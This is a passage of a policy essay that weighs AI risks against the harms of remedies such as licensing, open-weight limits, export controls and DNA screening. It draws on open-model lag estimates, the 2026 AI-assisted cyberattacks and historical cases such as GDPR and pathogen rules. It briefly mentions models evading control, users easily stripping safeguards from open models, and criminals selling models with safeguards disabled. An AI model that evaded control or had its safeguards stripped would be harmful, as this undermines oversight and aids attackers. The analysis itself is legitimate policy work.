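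Anyone who counts the political effects of ranking a danger high must also count the effects of ranking it low. Low-ranked dangers get less money and attention, and the first to suffer may be defences that restrict nobody, such as early warning of outbreaks. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives reasons to think this effect is large. Narayanan and Kapoor say schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against cyberattacks, and they call the government's record on such defences underwhelming. When they looked in May 2026 for federal efforts to coordinate against AI's cyber risks, they could cite only a letter from members of Congress asking for some. Legislators have to fund those defences, and they seldom vote money for a danger near the bottom of a list.

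## Choosing which remedy to count against a risk

Only the best remedy's harms count against a risk's priority, so whoever picks the remedy can largely decide the ranking. A critic can make bioterrorism look like a poor use of effort by pairing it with a worldwide ban on powerful models, even if screening DNA orders would prevent most attacks and do little harm. An advocate can make the opposite mistake with loss of control by pairing it with a law that only makes developers publish safety plans, then assuming the danger can be solved with little harm.

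Most remedies remove only part of a danger, so the choice between a mild one and a harsh one depends on how much more loss the harsh one prevents and how much more harm it does. Suppose a danger has an expected loss of $10 billion. A mild remedy removes 40 percent of it and does $0.5 billion of harm, for a net gain of $3.5 billion. A harsh remedy removes 70 percent and does $4 billion of harm, for a net gain of $3 billion. The mild remedy is better, so only its $0.5 billion of harm counts against the danger. If the expected loss is $20 billion and the harms stay the same, the net gains become $7.5 billion and $10 billion, and the harsh remedy is better. The net gains are equal at an expected loss of (4 − 0.5) ÷ (0.7 − 0.4), or about $11.7 billion.

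Two people can therefore agree on what every remedy would do and still count different remedies against a risk, because they disagree about how large the danger is. This is a difficulty for skeptics, because if the danger is as small as they think, its best remedy is probably a mild one, and the harms of licensing don't affect its priority. Those harms matter most to someone who thinks the danger is large.

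### Restrictions on models and chips

Proposals to license frontier models often borrow from the way the FDA approves drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this *approval regulation*, in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and grants a licence based at least partly on the results. They give several reasons why simply copying the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI badly. Officials would struggle to define the product, because a model's abilities change with the software around it, whereas a pharmacy sells the same pill that was tested in the trial. Nobody can attach reliable probabilities to many of the harms, and some harms can spread to people who never used the product. Different companies may also train, adapt and sell a model, which makes it unclear who should apply for the licence. Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and experience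 with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems.

Approval needs tests that predict harm and officials who can judge those tests. It also burdens developers and their customers, who must wait for a decision. Even its supporters would save it for later or for extreme cases. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for serious consideration of approval regulation, but makes seven recommendations for the groundwork. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) reserves licensing for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. It adds that licensing a model's release does not prevent theft before release, so a government might need to license development as well. A skeptic who counts the harms of licensing against catastrophic risks should, like these supporters, have to show that milder rules would not be enough.

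A limit on open weights forbids developers to publish models above some level of ability but lets them sell access. Under *tiered release*, a developer offers a new ability first to vetted users, such as hospital security teams, and to the public later or never. Both remedies need a test for the dangerous ability, and tiered release also needs a way to check who the users are. Honest users bear most of the burden, including academics who want to study a model's internals and small companies that want to run one on their own machines. The safeguards inside a published model can't replace a limit because, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains, users can easily bypass them.

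Export controls can apply to chips or to models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that chip sellers apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check that the chips were still in their data centres. Firmware could make a chip report which country it is in and shut down if someone smuggles it abroad. The scheme needs more inspectors than governments now have, and its burden falls on chip makers and their foreign buyers rather than on ordinary users of AI. Controls on models are harder to apply, as Anthropic found in June 2026, because the developer has to know which of its users are foreign.

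### Rules for developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely on disclosure rather than permission. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Such a law needs officials who will read the reports and can act on them. Its burden is mostly paperwork for a few large companies. But this mild remedy can't replace a harsher one, because a published safety plan doesn't stop a terrorist who has already downloaded a model. Its main value is the information it gives legislators. If the incident reports show that models often evade control, legislators will know that they need a stronger remedy.

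Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think gathering such information is arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now. They want the rules to apply to companies rather than particular models or uses. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which would spare start-ups and reduce the pressure towards a concentrated market. They count only five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States.

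SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, illustrates the trouble with rules for models. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI's o1 gives better answers when it has longer to compute after a user asks a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but would almost certainly have escaped the bill. Counting the operations is also hard, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing that generates artificial training data. A rule that instead applied only to models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

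A law for companies can cover dangers that a test of a finished model would miss, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a model used only internally. It therefore suits loss of control better than approval before release does, because dangerous behaviour may emerge during training. It is a poor match for terrorism, because a company that spends far less than $1 billion may reproduce last year's abilities and publish them. It is also not necessarily mild, since Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, and a legislature could require a licence.

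### Defences nearer the harm

Patching is a resilience measure that repairs software flaws before attackers exploit them, and AI has made part of this work much faster. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Installing the patches is the slow step. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that web browsers get frequent updates, while power and water systems can go unpatched for years or decades. The operators of these systems bear the burden of patching, but they may be unable to switch the systems off, or the company that wrote the software may have closed.

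DNA order screening requires suppliers to check customers and sequences before shipping. Nearly every supplier has to take part, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Screening is also hard to classify as either resilience or restriction, since it works by denying some people a product. Hendrycks and his co-authors even cite it as a model for how AI companies should detect and refuse dangerous requests.

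### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the most developed argument for keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands. They think everyone should have a technology that helps defenders more than attackers. If it helps attackers more and the harm can grow to a catastrophic scale, they think governments should limit its spread. They consider it debatable whether to limit a technology that helps attackers more but does only local harm.

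They think AI helps attackers more than defenders in biology, because a pathogen can spread before anyone develops a treatment, and many known viruses still have no cure. They say the same of attacks on infrastructure, where defenders have to fix every flaw because one unpatched flaw is enough for an attacker.

Restriction is more promising if its targets are weak. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop terrorists and small rogue states, not China. They estimate that Chinese nationals are more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and think securing those companies against a superpower would take years and drive away talent. Terrorists are easier to shut out. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise when it released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A similar group today could hardly train its own frontier model,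 so it would depend on someone else to publish one or sell access.

The three authors cite the precedent of export controls on uranium, chemical ingredients and biological agents, and credit these controls with helping to keep attacks with weapons of mass destruction rare. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States also helped to secure its former rival's uranium and chemical weapons. The authors hope China will likewise see an interest in denying AI to terrorists, and they propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

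Some advocates of nonproliferation propose a narrower plan than the policies skeptics usually attack. They doubt that licensing suits AI models, since good practice may change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest liability instead, under which the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm. Virologists who proved their identity and need could still get full access. Critics who count every harm of licensing against nonproliferation are therefore counting the harms of a remedy that these advocates avoid. However, the plan also includes compulsory government tests of a model's safeguards, which would amount to licensing if developers could not release models that failed.

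The argument about chips is the plan's weakest part. Hendrycks and his co-authors report a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing used to train a model and its performance on benchmarks, and infer that limits on computing would substantially limit terrorists. The correlation is good evidence that more computing produces better models, but it doesn't show that a particular dangerous ability will always need as much computing as it did when it first appeared.

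### Restriction as a way to buy time

Toner argues against indefinite nonproliferation because a given AI ability keeps getting cheaper. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Governments could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, the security expert Bruce Schneier similarly expects smaller and cheaper open models to defeat the safeguards of large AI companies in the long term.

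Restriction can still give defenders time to prepare. Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the period between when an ability first appears in a frontier model and when it spreads to everyone else. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could teach power grid operators what to expect, build the newest models' skills into security software, stockpile masks and expand vaccine production capacity. Toner, who claims no expertise in biology or computer security, offers these only as examples. Delaying open releases lengthens the buffer, and so does earlier warning, for instance from trials of how much a model helps people make weapons.

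The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose hospitals can install each month a twelfth of the repairs they need. A six-month buffer lets them finish half, and a further three-month delay brings them to three quarters. If they install nothing, the delay only postpones the attacks. A short restriction and a repair programme therefore belong together as one option, and an analyst who evaluates them separately will undervalue both.

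Slow patching supports the claim by Hendrycks and his co-authors that attackers have the advantage, but it also weakens the case for a short delay. A power station that goes a decade without patches will still be vulnerable when a delay of a few months ends, so its operator would need a quicker defence, such as disconnecting old equipment from the internet.

Toner admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. Toner also suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want less than they seem to. They talk about terrorists because an AI takeover sounds "wacky", but when pressed they ask for delays of a year or two and better protection against theft. How long supporters want a restriction to last matters when weighing its harms, because a one-year delay doesn't need the surveillance that a permanent ban would eventually require.

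### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Without new restrictions, the gap between closed and open models limits how much time defenders get. Raschka (2026) measured this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

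These figures grow by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, its lag was only 64 days. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so it has not steadily shrunk.

Estimates of the lag are longer for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cyber tasks and simulated networks. It found that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar figure in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch's own index of cyber ability and a newer open model.

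| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

A model can be close to the frontier in general and further behind at hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's scale when it came out, yet UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. (CAISI is the American government's centre for testing AI.)

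A lag in months also doesn't show how much ability separates the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the testers had deliberately built with no way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the cost of the fastest run at about $50. It adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but anyone could do that to an open model. If the recent lag holds, an open model with this ability could appear within about half a year.

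The estimates also don't account for private models that may have reached the same scores earlier, giving companies time to warn defenders. They leave out criminals who use a closed model through a stolen or resold account and so don't have to wait.

Raschka's numbers give a rough idea of how much a ban on open weights might lengthen the lag. If only the United States had banned them, the lag would still have been 93 days, because the leading open model is Chinese. If only China had banned them, the lag would have been 177 days, or 12 weeks longer. This assumes that developers elsewhere would have released the same models on the same dates.

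For some dangers even a worldwide ban would come too late. Toner judged in 2025 that models able to help novices make known pathogens were already clearly on the way. Open models lag by well under a year, so they have probably caught up since, unless their developers kept the relevant knowledge out of them. If they have caught up, the best remedy for this danger has to be a defence, such as screening or faster vaccine production.

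### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Since September 2026, the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in cyberattacks that use AI, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers use *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that let a model search for and exploit weaknesses with little human help. Security teams originally used such tools to test their own defences. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC said attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access to closed models.

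Supporters of restriction can cite this as evidence that the spread of capable models does harm. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. His view agrees with what Hendrycks and his co-authors say about infrastructure.

Skeptics can cite the same agency, which found that the attackers had exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them.

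Both arguments need qualifying. Good practice could have prevented the attacks, but the victims had not adopted it, often despite years of advice. The NCSC's finding also covers only the attacks it has seen, and noisy attacks are the easiest to see. The agency warns that later frameworks may be stealthier. It is also hard to name a restriction that would have stopped these attacks. Licensing new frontier models would not have removed the open models that attackers already had. Identity checks on customers might have hindered the resellers, and they burden honest users much less than licensing does. But Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that underground markets were also selling models with their safeguards disabled, so a determined criminal would have had other options.

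The evidence is also very recent. On November 3, officials still said experts had not seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws software makers were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the rise since September. The two statements may be about different things, because the attackers mostly exploited old weaknesses, not newly discovered ones.

The autumn attacks involved computers, where a company can change an exposed password in minutes, so they are a poor guide to which remedy should count against bioterrorism.

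### Whether licensing can be both unenforceable and stifling

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that licensing can hardly be both unenforceable and stifling. The usual reply is that licensing can stifle honest companies, which will obey it, while criminals ignore it.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because most attackers download or rent models that companies have made rather than train their own. If every developer obeyed a ban on publishing dangerous models, a terrorist who ignored the ban would find no new ones to download.

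A better reply is that a national law may not bind foreign developers. An American law could stop every American company from publishing powerful models but leave Moonshot free to continue, which would stifle American developers while attackers lost little or nothing. Licensing can have both faults if it applies in only one country, though a treaty that covered the main developers would weaken this reply. Another reply is that training costs are falling, so a law might hold companies back for years and then fail once small groups could train dangerous models themselves. But in those years the law would also have kept some models from attackers, and a fair estimate has to include that benefit.

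Mowshowitz's objection does succeed against anyone who combines the faults of two different laws, for example by opposing a licence both because it is futile if loosely enforced and because it may require intrusive surveillance if strictly enforced.

### Whether governments will pay for resilience

A defence that nobody will adopt is no real alternative to restriction. The NCSC's finding that good practice would stop nearly all the attacks is encouraging, but it also shows how much organizations leave undone. In the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, an announcement of November 2026, officials said that "tech on the cheap" had left British organizations exposed and called for urgent investment, but that call does not itself provide the money. An organization that saves money on security often doesn't suffer all the harm from an attack. If a water company spends too little on security, an attack can leave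 its customers without water, so leaving the decision to the company will probably produce too little protection.

Governments can also withdraw a defence. Toner's list of useful measures includes rules for screening DNA orders under President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Underfunding also weakens some defences more than others. If a government pays to protect only half of its hospitals, those hospitals are still safer, but if only half of all DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can buy from the other half.

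An analyst who wants to persuade a government should therefore consider how much a campaign would raise the chance of each remedy being adopted. In the example above, the mild remedy was worth $3.5 billion and the harsh one $3 billion. If campaigning for the mild remedy would raise its chance of adoption by 2 percentage points, the campaign is worth $70 million. If spending the same money on the harsh remedy would raise its chance by 10 points, that campaign is worth $300 million. The money would then be better spent promoting the harsh remedy, even though the mild one is the better policy.

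The same discount applies to restrictions. A ban on publishing models with expert skill in virology would need China's agreement, and a licensing law would need a majority in the legislature. Comparing resilience as governments really fund it with a perfectly enforced treaty unfairly favours restriction, while comparing generously funded defences with a clumsy emergency order unfairly favours resilience.

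How much to discount a remedy also depends on who is ranking the risks. A charity has to take a government's reluctance as given, at least until it can change that reluctance. A legislature that has the power to fund DNA screening can't dismiss screening as unrealistic just because its own members don't intend to vote for it.

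## Estimating the harm that restrictions do

A restriction on AI can do several kinds of harm at once, and an estimate that doesn't separate them is hard to check. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, collected cases in which American efforts to protect health and the environment created new risks. They called the risk that a policy is meant to reduce the *target risk*, and any risk that results from the policy a *countervailing risk*. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, describes how fuel-economy standards for cars had such effects. Efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drive more. The standards also made new cars more expensive, which gave people a reason to keep their old, less efficient ones. Carmakers met the standards partly by building smaller cars, which exposed people to more injury and death in crashes.

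### Four kinds of trade-off

Graham and Wiener sorted countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The examples in this table apply their scheme to AI.

| | Same type of harm | Different type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | *Risk offset*: After a ban on open weights, a country's hospitals all rely on one model to detect intruders. A flaw in it lets in some of the hackers that the ban aimed to stop. | *Risk substitution*: Licensing protects a country from bioterrorism, but leaves its citizens with two chatbot companies that decide which political questions to answer. |
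| **Different people** | *Risk transfer*: Only American hospitals may use a new model to find flaws in their software, so hackers turn to hospitals abroad. | *Risk transformation*: Export controls meant to prevent attacks on American cities stop a laboratory in Kenya from using a model to develop a malaria drug. |

An offset belongs in the estimate of how much the remedy reduces the danger. If the ban stops 30 attacks a year and the flaw allows 12, the reduction is 18, and an analyst who also lists the 12 as a separate harm counts them twice. A transfer is also easy to measure in attacks, but someone has to decide whether attacks on foreigners count. A national health ministry might leave them out, but a charity that values everyone's life equally would have to include them. The other two kinds require a judgment, which no typology can supply, about how many attacks a remedy must prevent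 to justify a narrower public debate or a later malaria drug.

Regulators often miss these effects, according to Graham and Wiener, because the people harmed fall outside the regulators' mandate or have no voice in the decision. An agency told to prevent mass-casualty attacks has little reason to think about a laboratory in Kenya. Graham and Wiener also blame Congress for dividing responsibility for risks among many laws and committees.

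Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, sorted the same effects by how directly the policy causes them. Some harms come from the remedy itself, as when workers stripping asbestos from a school release fibres into the air that would otherwise have stayed in place. Other harms depend on how people respond. When the United States banned cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, consumers turned to saccharin, which also came under suspicion of causing cancer. People may also take less care because a rule makes them feel safe, or suffer worse health because its cost makes them poorer.

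Most of the harms that critics expect from AI restrictions are indirect in this way, so an estimate should spell out the steps. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that licensing drives out most small developers, a 40 percent chance that hospitals then settle on a single model, and a 10 percent chance that attackers then find a serious flaw in it. Each figure must assume that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2 percent. That may still matter a great deal, but it is far lower than a reader would guess from a vivid account of the whole sequence.

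### How restrictions do harm

Licensing can concentrate a market because much of its cost is the same for every applicant. A company with $10 billion in sales can easily pay $20 million for tests and lawyers, but a start-up with $30 million in sales probably can't. Some small developers never start, and others leave and lose their customers to the companies that remain. Those companies can then charge more, and a flaw in one of their models reaches more users.

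Shared flaws do more damage when the victims could otherwise have helped one another. Suppose every supplier has a 10 percent chance each year of a flaw that closes all the hospitals using its model. The expected share of hospitals closed is 10 percent whether there is one supplier or ten equal ones, so concentration makes no difference if each closure does the same harm. But patients can usually go to another hospital if most are open, so the harm grows faster than the number of closures. If it grows with the square of the share closed, and the ten suppliers' failures are independent, a single supplier causes about five times as much expected harm as ten.

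That is probably too pessimistic about concentration. A large supplier may spend more on security, and ten models trained in similar ways may share many flaws. More suppliers also give a terrorist more chances to find a model with poor safeguards.

Restriction can also keep out people who would have found problems or fixed them. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that when only a few companies can develop state-of-the-art models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. If they overlook a dangerous tendency, or their employer would rather not publicize it, nobody else can discover it by examining the model. Defenders lose access too, so a small software company that can't check its code with the newest model may learn of a flaw only when a hacker who used the model through a stolen account exploits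 it.

The size of this harm depends on what research outsiders can still do. A licensing law could require developers to admit vetted researchers, which might give outsiders more access to closed models than they have now. Some research would work nearly as well on an older open model. A study of how models store facts, for example, may not need the newest model, but researchers do need it to study what it can do.

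Any licence also gives officials something to withhold. A developer waiting for approval might hear that a minister dislikes its chatbot's answers about an election, and change them without being told to. There would be no order for a court to review, and users might never find out. Officials have more of this leverage when the criteria are vague and a refusal is final. Published tests, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce it. Officials also have more leverage when the market has only a few companies, because a small number is easier to pressure.

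Secrecy does a different kind of harm, because it makes mistakes harder to correct. Officials might restrict a model because a classified test found that it could design a pathogen, when the testers had accepted as correct instructions that would fail in a laboratory. Outside biologists can't point out the error if they can't see the test. A mistaken secret finding that a model is safe is at least as serious, because it may lead a government to fail to act when it should. Officials who have based further decisions on a test also have a reason not to reopen it. Independent reviewers with security clearances would catch some errors, though probably fewer than a whole profession would.

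Nobody has measured these mechanisms under a law that licenses frontier models, and the American controls of June 2026 lasted less than a month. Better measurements exist for older restrictions on other technologies, but those restrictions are less similar to such a law.

### Web suppliers after Europe's privacy law

On May 25, 2018, the European Union began to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines how the GDPR affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience statistics and similar services. The researchers visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

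A week after enforcement began, the average site used 12.4 suppliers, down from 14.5. Sites tended to keep the biggest ones. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero when a market is split among many tiny companies. It rose from 146 to 171, or 17 percent, across all suppliers, and by 25 percent among advertising suppliers.

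Both changes had largely disappeared by the end of 2018, except that advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before. The harm may have been temporary. But regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw others do so without penalty. In that case, a law that officials enforce could have a lasting effect.

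Johnson and colleagues could not settle this, because the law affected so many websites that they had no good comparison group. Sites' use of suppliers had also been growing for years, so without the law the average site might have had more suppliers in December than in May. The figures from the first week are more reliable, since a long-term trend can't explain a sudden drop. The study measured market shares but not suppliers' prices.

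The most useful finding for AI is that customers can concentrate a market even when the law keeps no company out. The researchers suggest that websites may have preferred large suppliers because those suppliers had better products or seemed more likely to comply with the law. A hospital that feared liability for its AI model might also choose the best-known developer. Licensing could concentrate a market more than the GDPR did because it can bar a company altogether.

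The figure of 17 percent doesn't apply to AI developers. Even after the rise, the web suppliers' index was far below 2,500, the level above which American regulators considered a market highly concentrated. A market of five equally large AI developers would already have an index of 2,000, and if one left and the others shared its customers equally, the index would rise by 25 percent to 2,500.

The design of the penalties may also have mattered. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's global revenue. Sites with only a small share of European users dropped more suppliers than sites with a large share. The researchers guess that this was because a fine could far exceed what those few users were worth. If a small country threatened AI developers with similar fines, some might decide not to sell there.

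### Research on dangerous pathogens

American rules on dangerous pathogens are a closer match for restrictions that limit a model to vetted users. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier by pretending to run a laboratory. No law prohibited him from acquiring them, and he was eventually convicted of wire fraud. Congress responded by requiring laboratories to register before shipping or receiving certain pathogens and toxins, known as *select agents*. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the registration requirement to anyone who possessed select agents and added background checks.

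*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) reviews how these rules affected research. The most informative study, by Dias and colleagues (2010), compared work on anthrax and Ebola, which the rules covered, with work on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium they didn't cover. The last column of the table follows from that study's figures.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
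|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers became more expensive too, so the rules can't have caused the whole increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures are probably too high. Morse notes that the study didn't consider whether researchers had moved to costlier work, such as animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Funding also grew sharply after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may produce fewer papers per dollar whatever the rules are.

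The total number of papers went up. More institutions took part than before, although Dias and colleagues had expected research to gather around a few gatekeeper institutions. New scientists entered the field, though many did not stay. Americans published less with foreign colleagues on anthrax but not on Ebola. Nearly all the scientists the team interviewed complained about paperwork.

The benefits are even harder to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts of select agents and had one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. There are no earlier figures for comparison, because before 2002 officials didn't have a complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax. Many of the pathogens also occur in nature, where someone with training can collect them instead of stealing them. In one survey, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select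 agents, but the survey may have missed scientists who left the field because of the rules. Morse, whose review of the rules is fairly favourable, worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules.

The pathogen studies suggest that restricting access does not have to shrink outside research if qualified outsiders can get permission and a government pays for the work. This counts against the strongest predictions of harm to AI safety research, provided that restrictions on models come with similar permission and funding. The studies provide little evidence about a rule that would let only developers' own staff examine a model.

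The rules also did needless harm that an AI law could avoid. At first they imposed the same controls on every select agent, however dangerous. After complaints that this made it hard to study the milder ones, a federal panel chose 13 agents for the strictest security. An AI law could reserve its heaviest duties for models with particular dangerous abilities. But people in almost every occupation use AI models, while pathogens concern only a small part of science, so the same paperwork for each user would be a far greater burden in total.

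### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940, Congress gave the US Patent Office the power to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. An inventor who received an order could not disclose the invention without permission, got no patent while the order lasted and had no right of appeal. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one in 25 of the patent applications filed during the war, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. On November 30, 1945, it lifted nearly all the orders still in force.

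Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the sudden end of the programme to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. When it ended, inventions from 1940 had been secret for years, but those from 1945 only for months. Gross compared secret patents with public ones from the same year and technical class, then checked whether the difference between them changed from early filings to late ones. Comparing secret and public patents alone would not have isolated the effect of secrecy, because officials chose the more important inventions to hide.

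Among secret patents whose owners were not contractors in the government's wartime research programme, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940, after this adjustment. Contractors' patents showed no detectable effect, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share their inventions, especially with military suppliers. The difference appeared mainly in citing patents filed three or four years after the secret one, then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people forget the original ideas permanently.

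Companies that had received many secrecy orders in a technology were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. Roughly a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never considered keeping secret were in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

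The secrecy seems to have kept the inventions out of public view. Words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945. This evidence doesn't show whether foreign spies learned of the inventions. The study misses any follow-on patents granted before 1947, when the Patent Office began to print citations. It also covers companies in a war economy, which may behave differently from companies today.

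An order to keep AI methods secret might do similar harm, mostly to small developers without government customers. Frontier models change within months, so a delay of two or three years could prevent more inventions in AI than it did in chemistry. But while slower progress in synthetic rubber was a harm of secrecy, some of the lost AI inventions would be ones the restriction is meant to prevent, such as better ways to design viruses, and losing those would be a benefit.

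The wartime study can't test whether secrecy hides errors, because Gross counted inventions that people failed to build on, and that count can't reveal undetected mistakes. The programme's later history does bear on official leverage. When Congress made invention secrecy permanent in 1951, it limited each order to a renewable one-year term and let inventors appeal. Between 2005 and 2015, the office received 5.8 million applications and issued only 1,171 orders. The emergency power therefore outlasted the emergency, as critics of AI restrictions fear, but in a milder form and on a much smaller scale.

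### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, the United States restricted its export, so software companies could generally sell only weak versions abroad, often with 40-bit keys. A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try all 2^40 of these keys, about 1.1 trillion, in about 18 minutes. The same computer would need more than 10^22 years to try all the possible 128-bit keys, which Americans could use.

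Many websites and browsers continued to support the weak versions so that old software would still work. In 2015, about 15 years after the government had dropped most of the controls, security researchers showed that an attacker could trick some modern browsers and sites into using them, which put Americans and others at risk. This was a risk offset, since a policy meant to protect national security made American computers easier to attack.

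The history of the encryption controls doesn't show how much crime the weak keys made possible, or how much American intelligence agencies learned from them. The case also differs from AI because encryption mostly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The lesson applies best to a rule that would let developers sell foreigners only a version of a model that is poor at finding flaws. Foreign programmers would then leave more flaws in their software, which Americans also use.

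### Concentration without restriction

All of these studies tried to separate a rule's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. An estimate for AI has to do the same for the future. The harm of a remedy *r* is

*H*(*r*) = (expected harm with *r*) − (expected harm without *r*),

with both amounts measured over the same period. Suppose that two developers have 60 percent of a market today, and that in five years they would have 80 percent without a licensing law and 86 percent with one. The law is responsible for 6 percentage points. A critic who compares the market under the law with today's market would blame it for 26.

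Open weights may do less to prevent the concentration of power in AI than their supporters hope, in which case banning them would also do less harm. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2024 that "open" AI still depends on a few large companies. Running a downloaded model at scale requires chips and data centres, and building a competitor also requires data, skilled labour and development software, none of which come with the weights. They concluded that openness alone does not break up this concentration of power.

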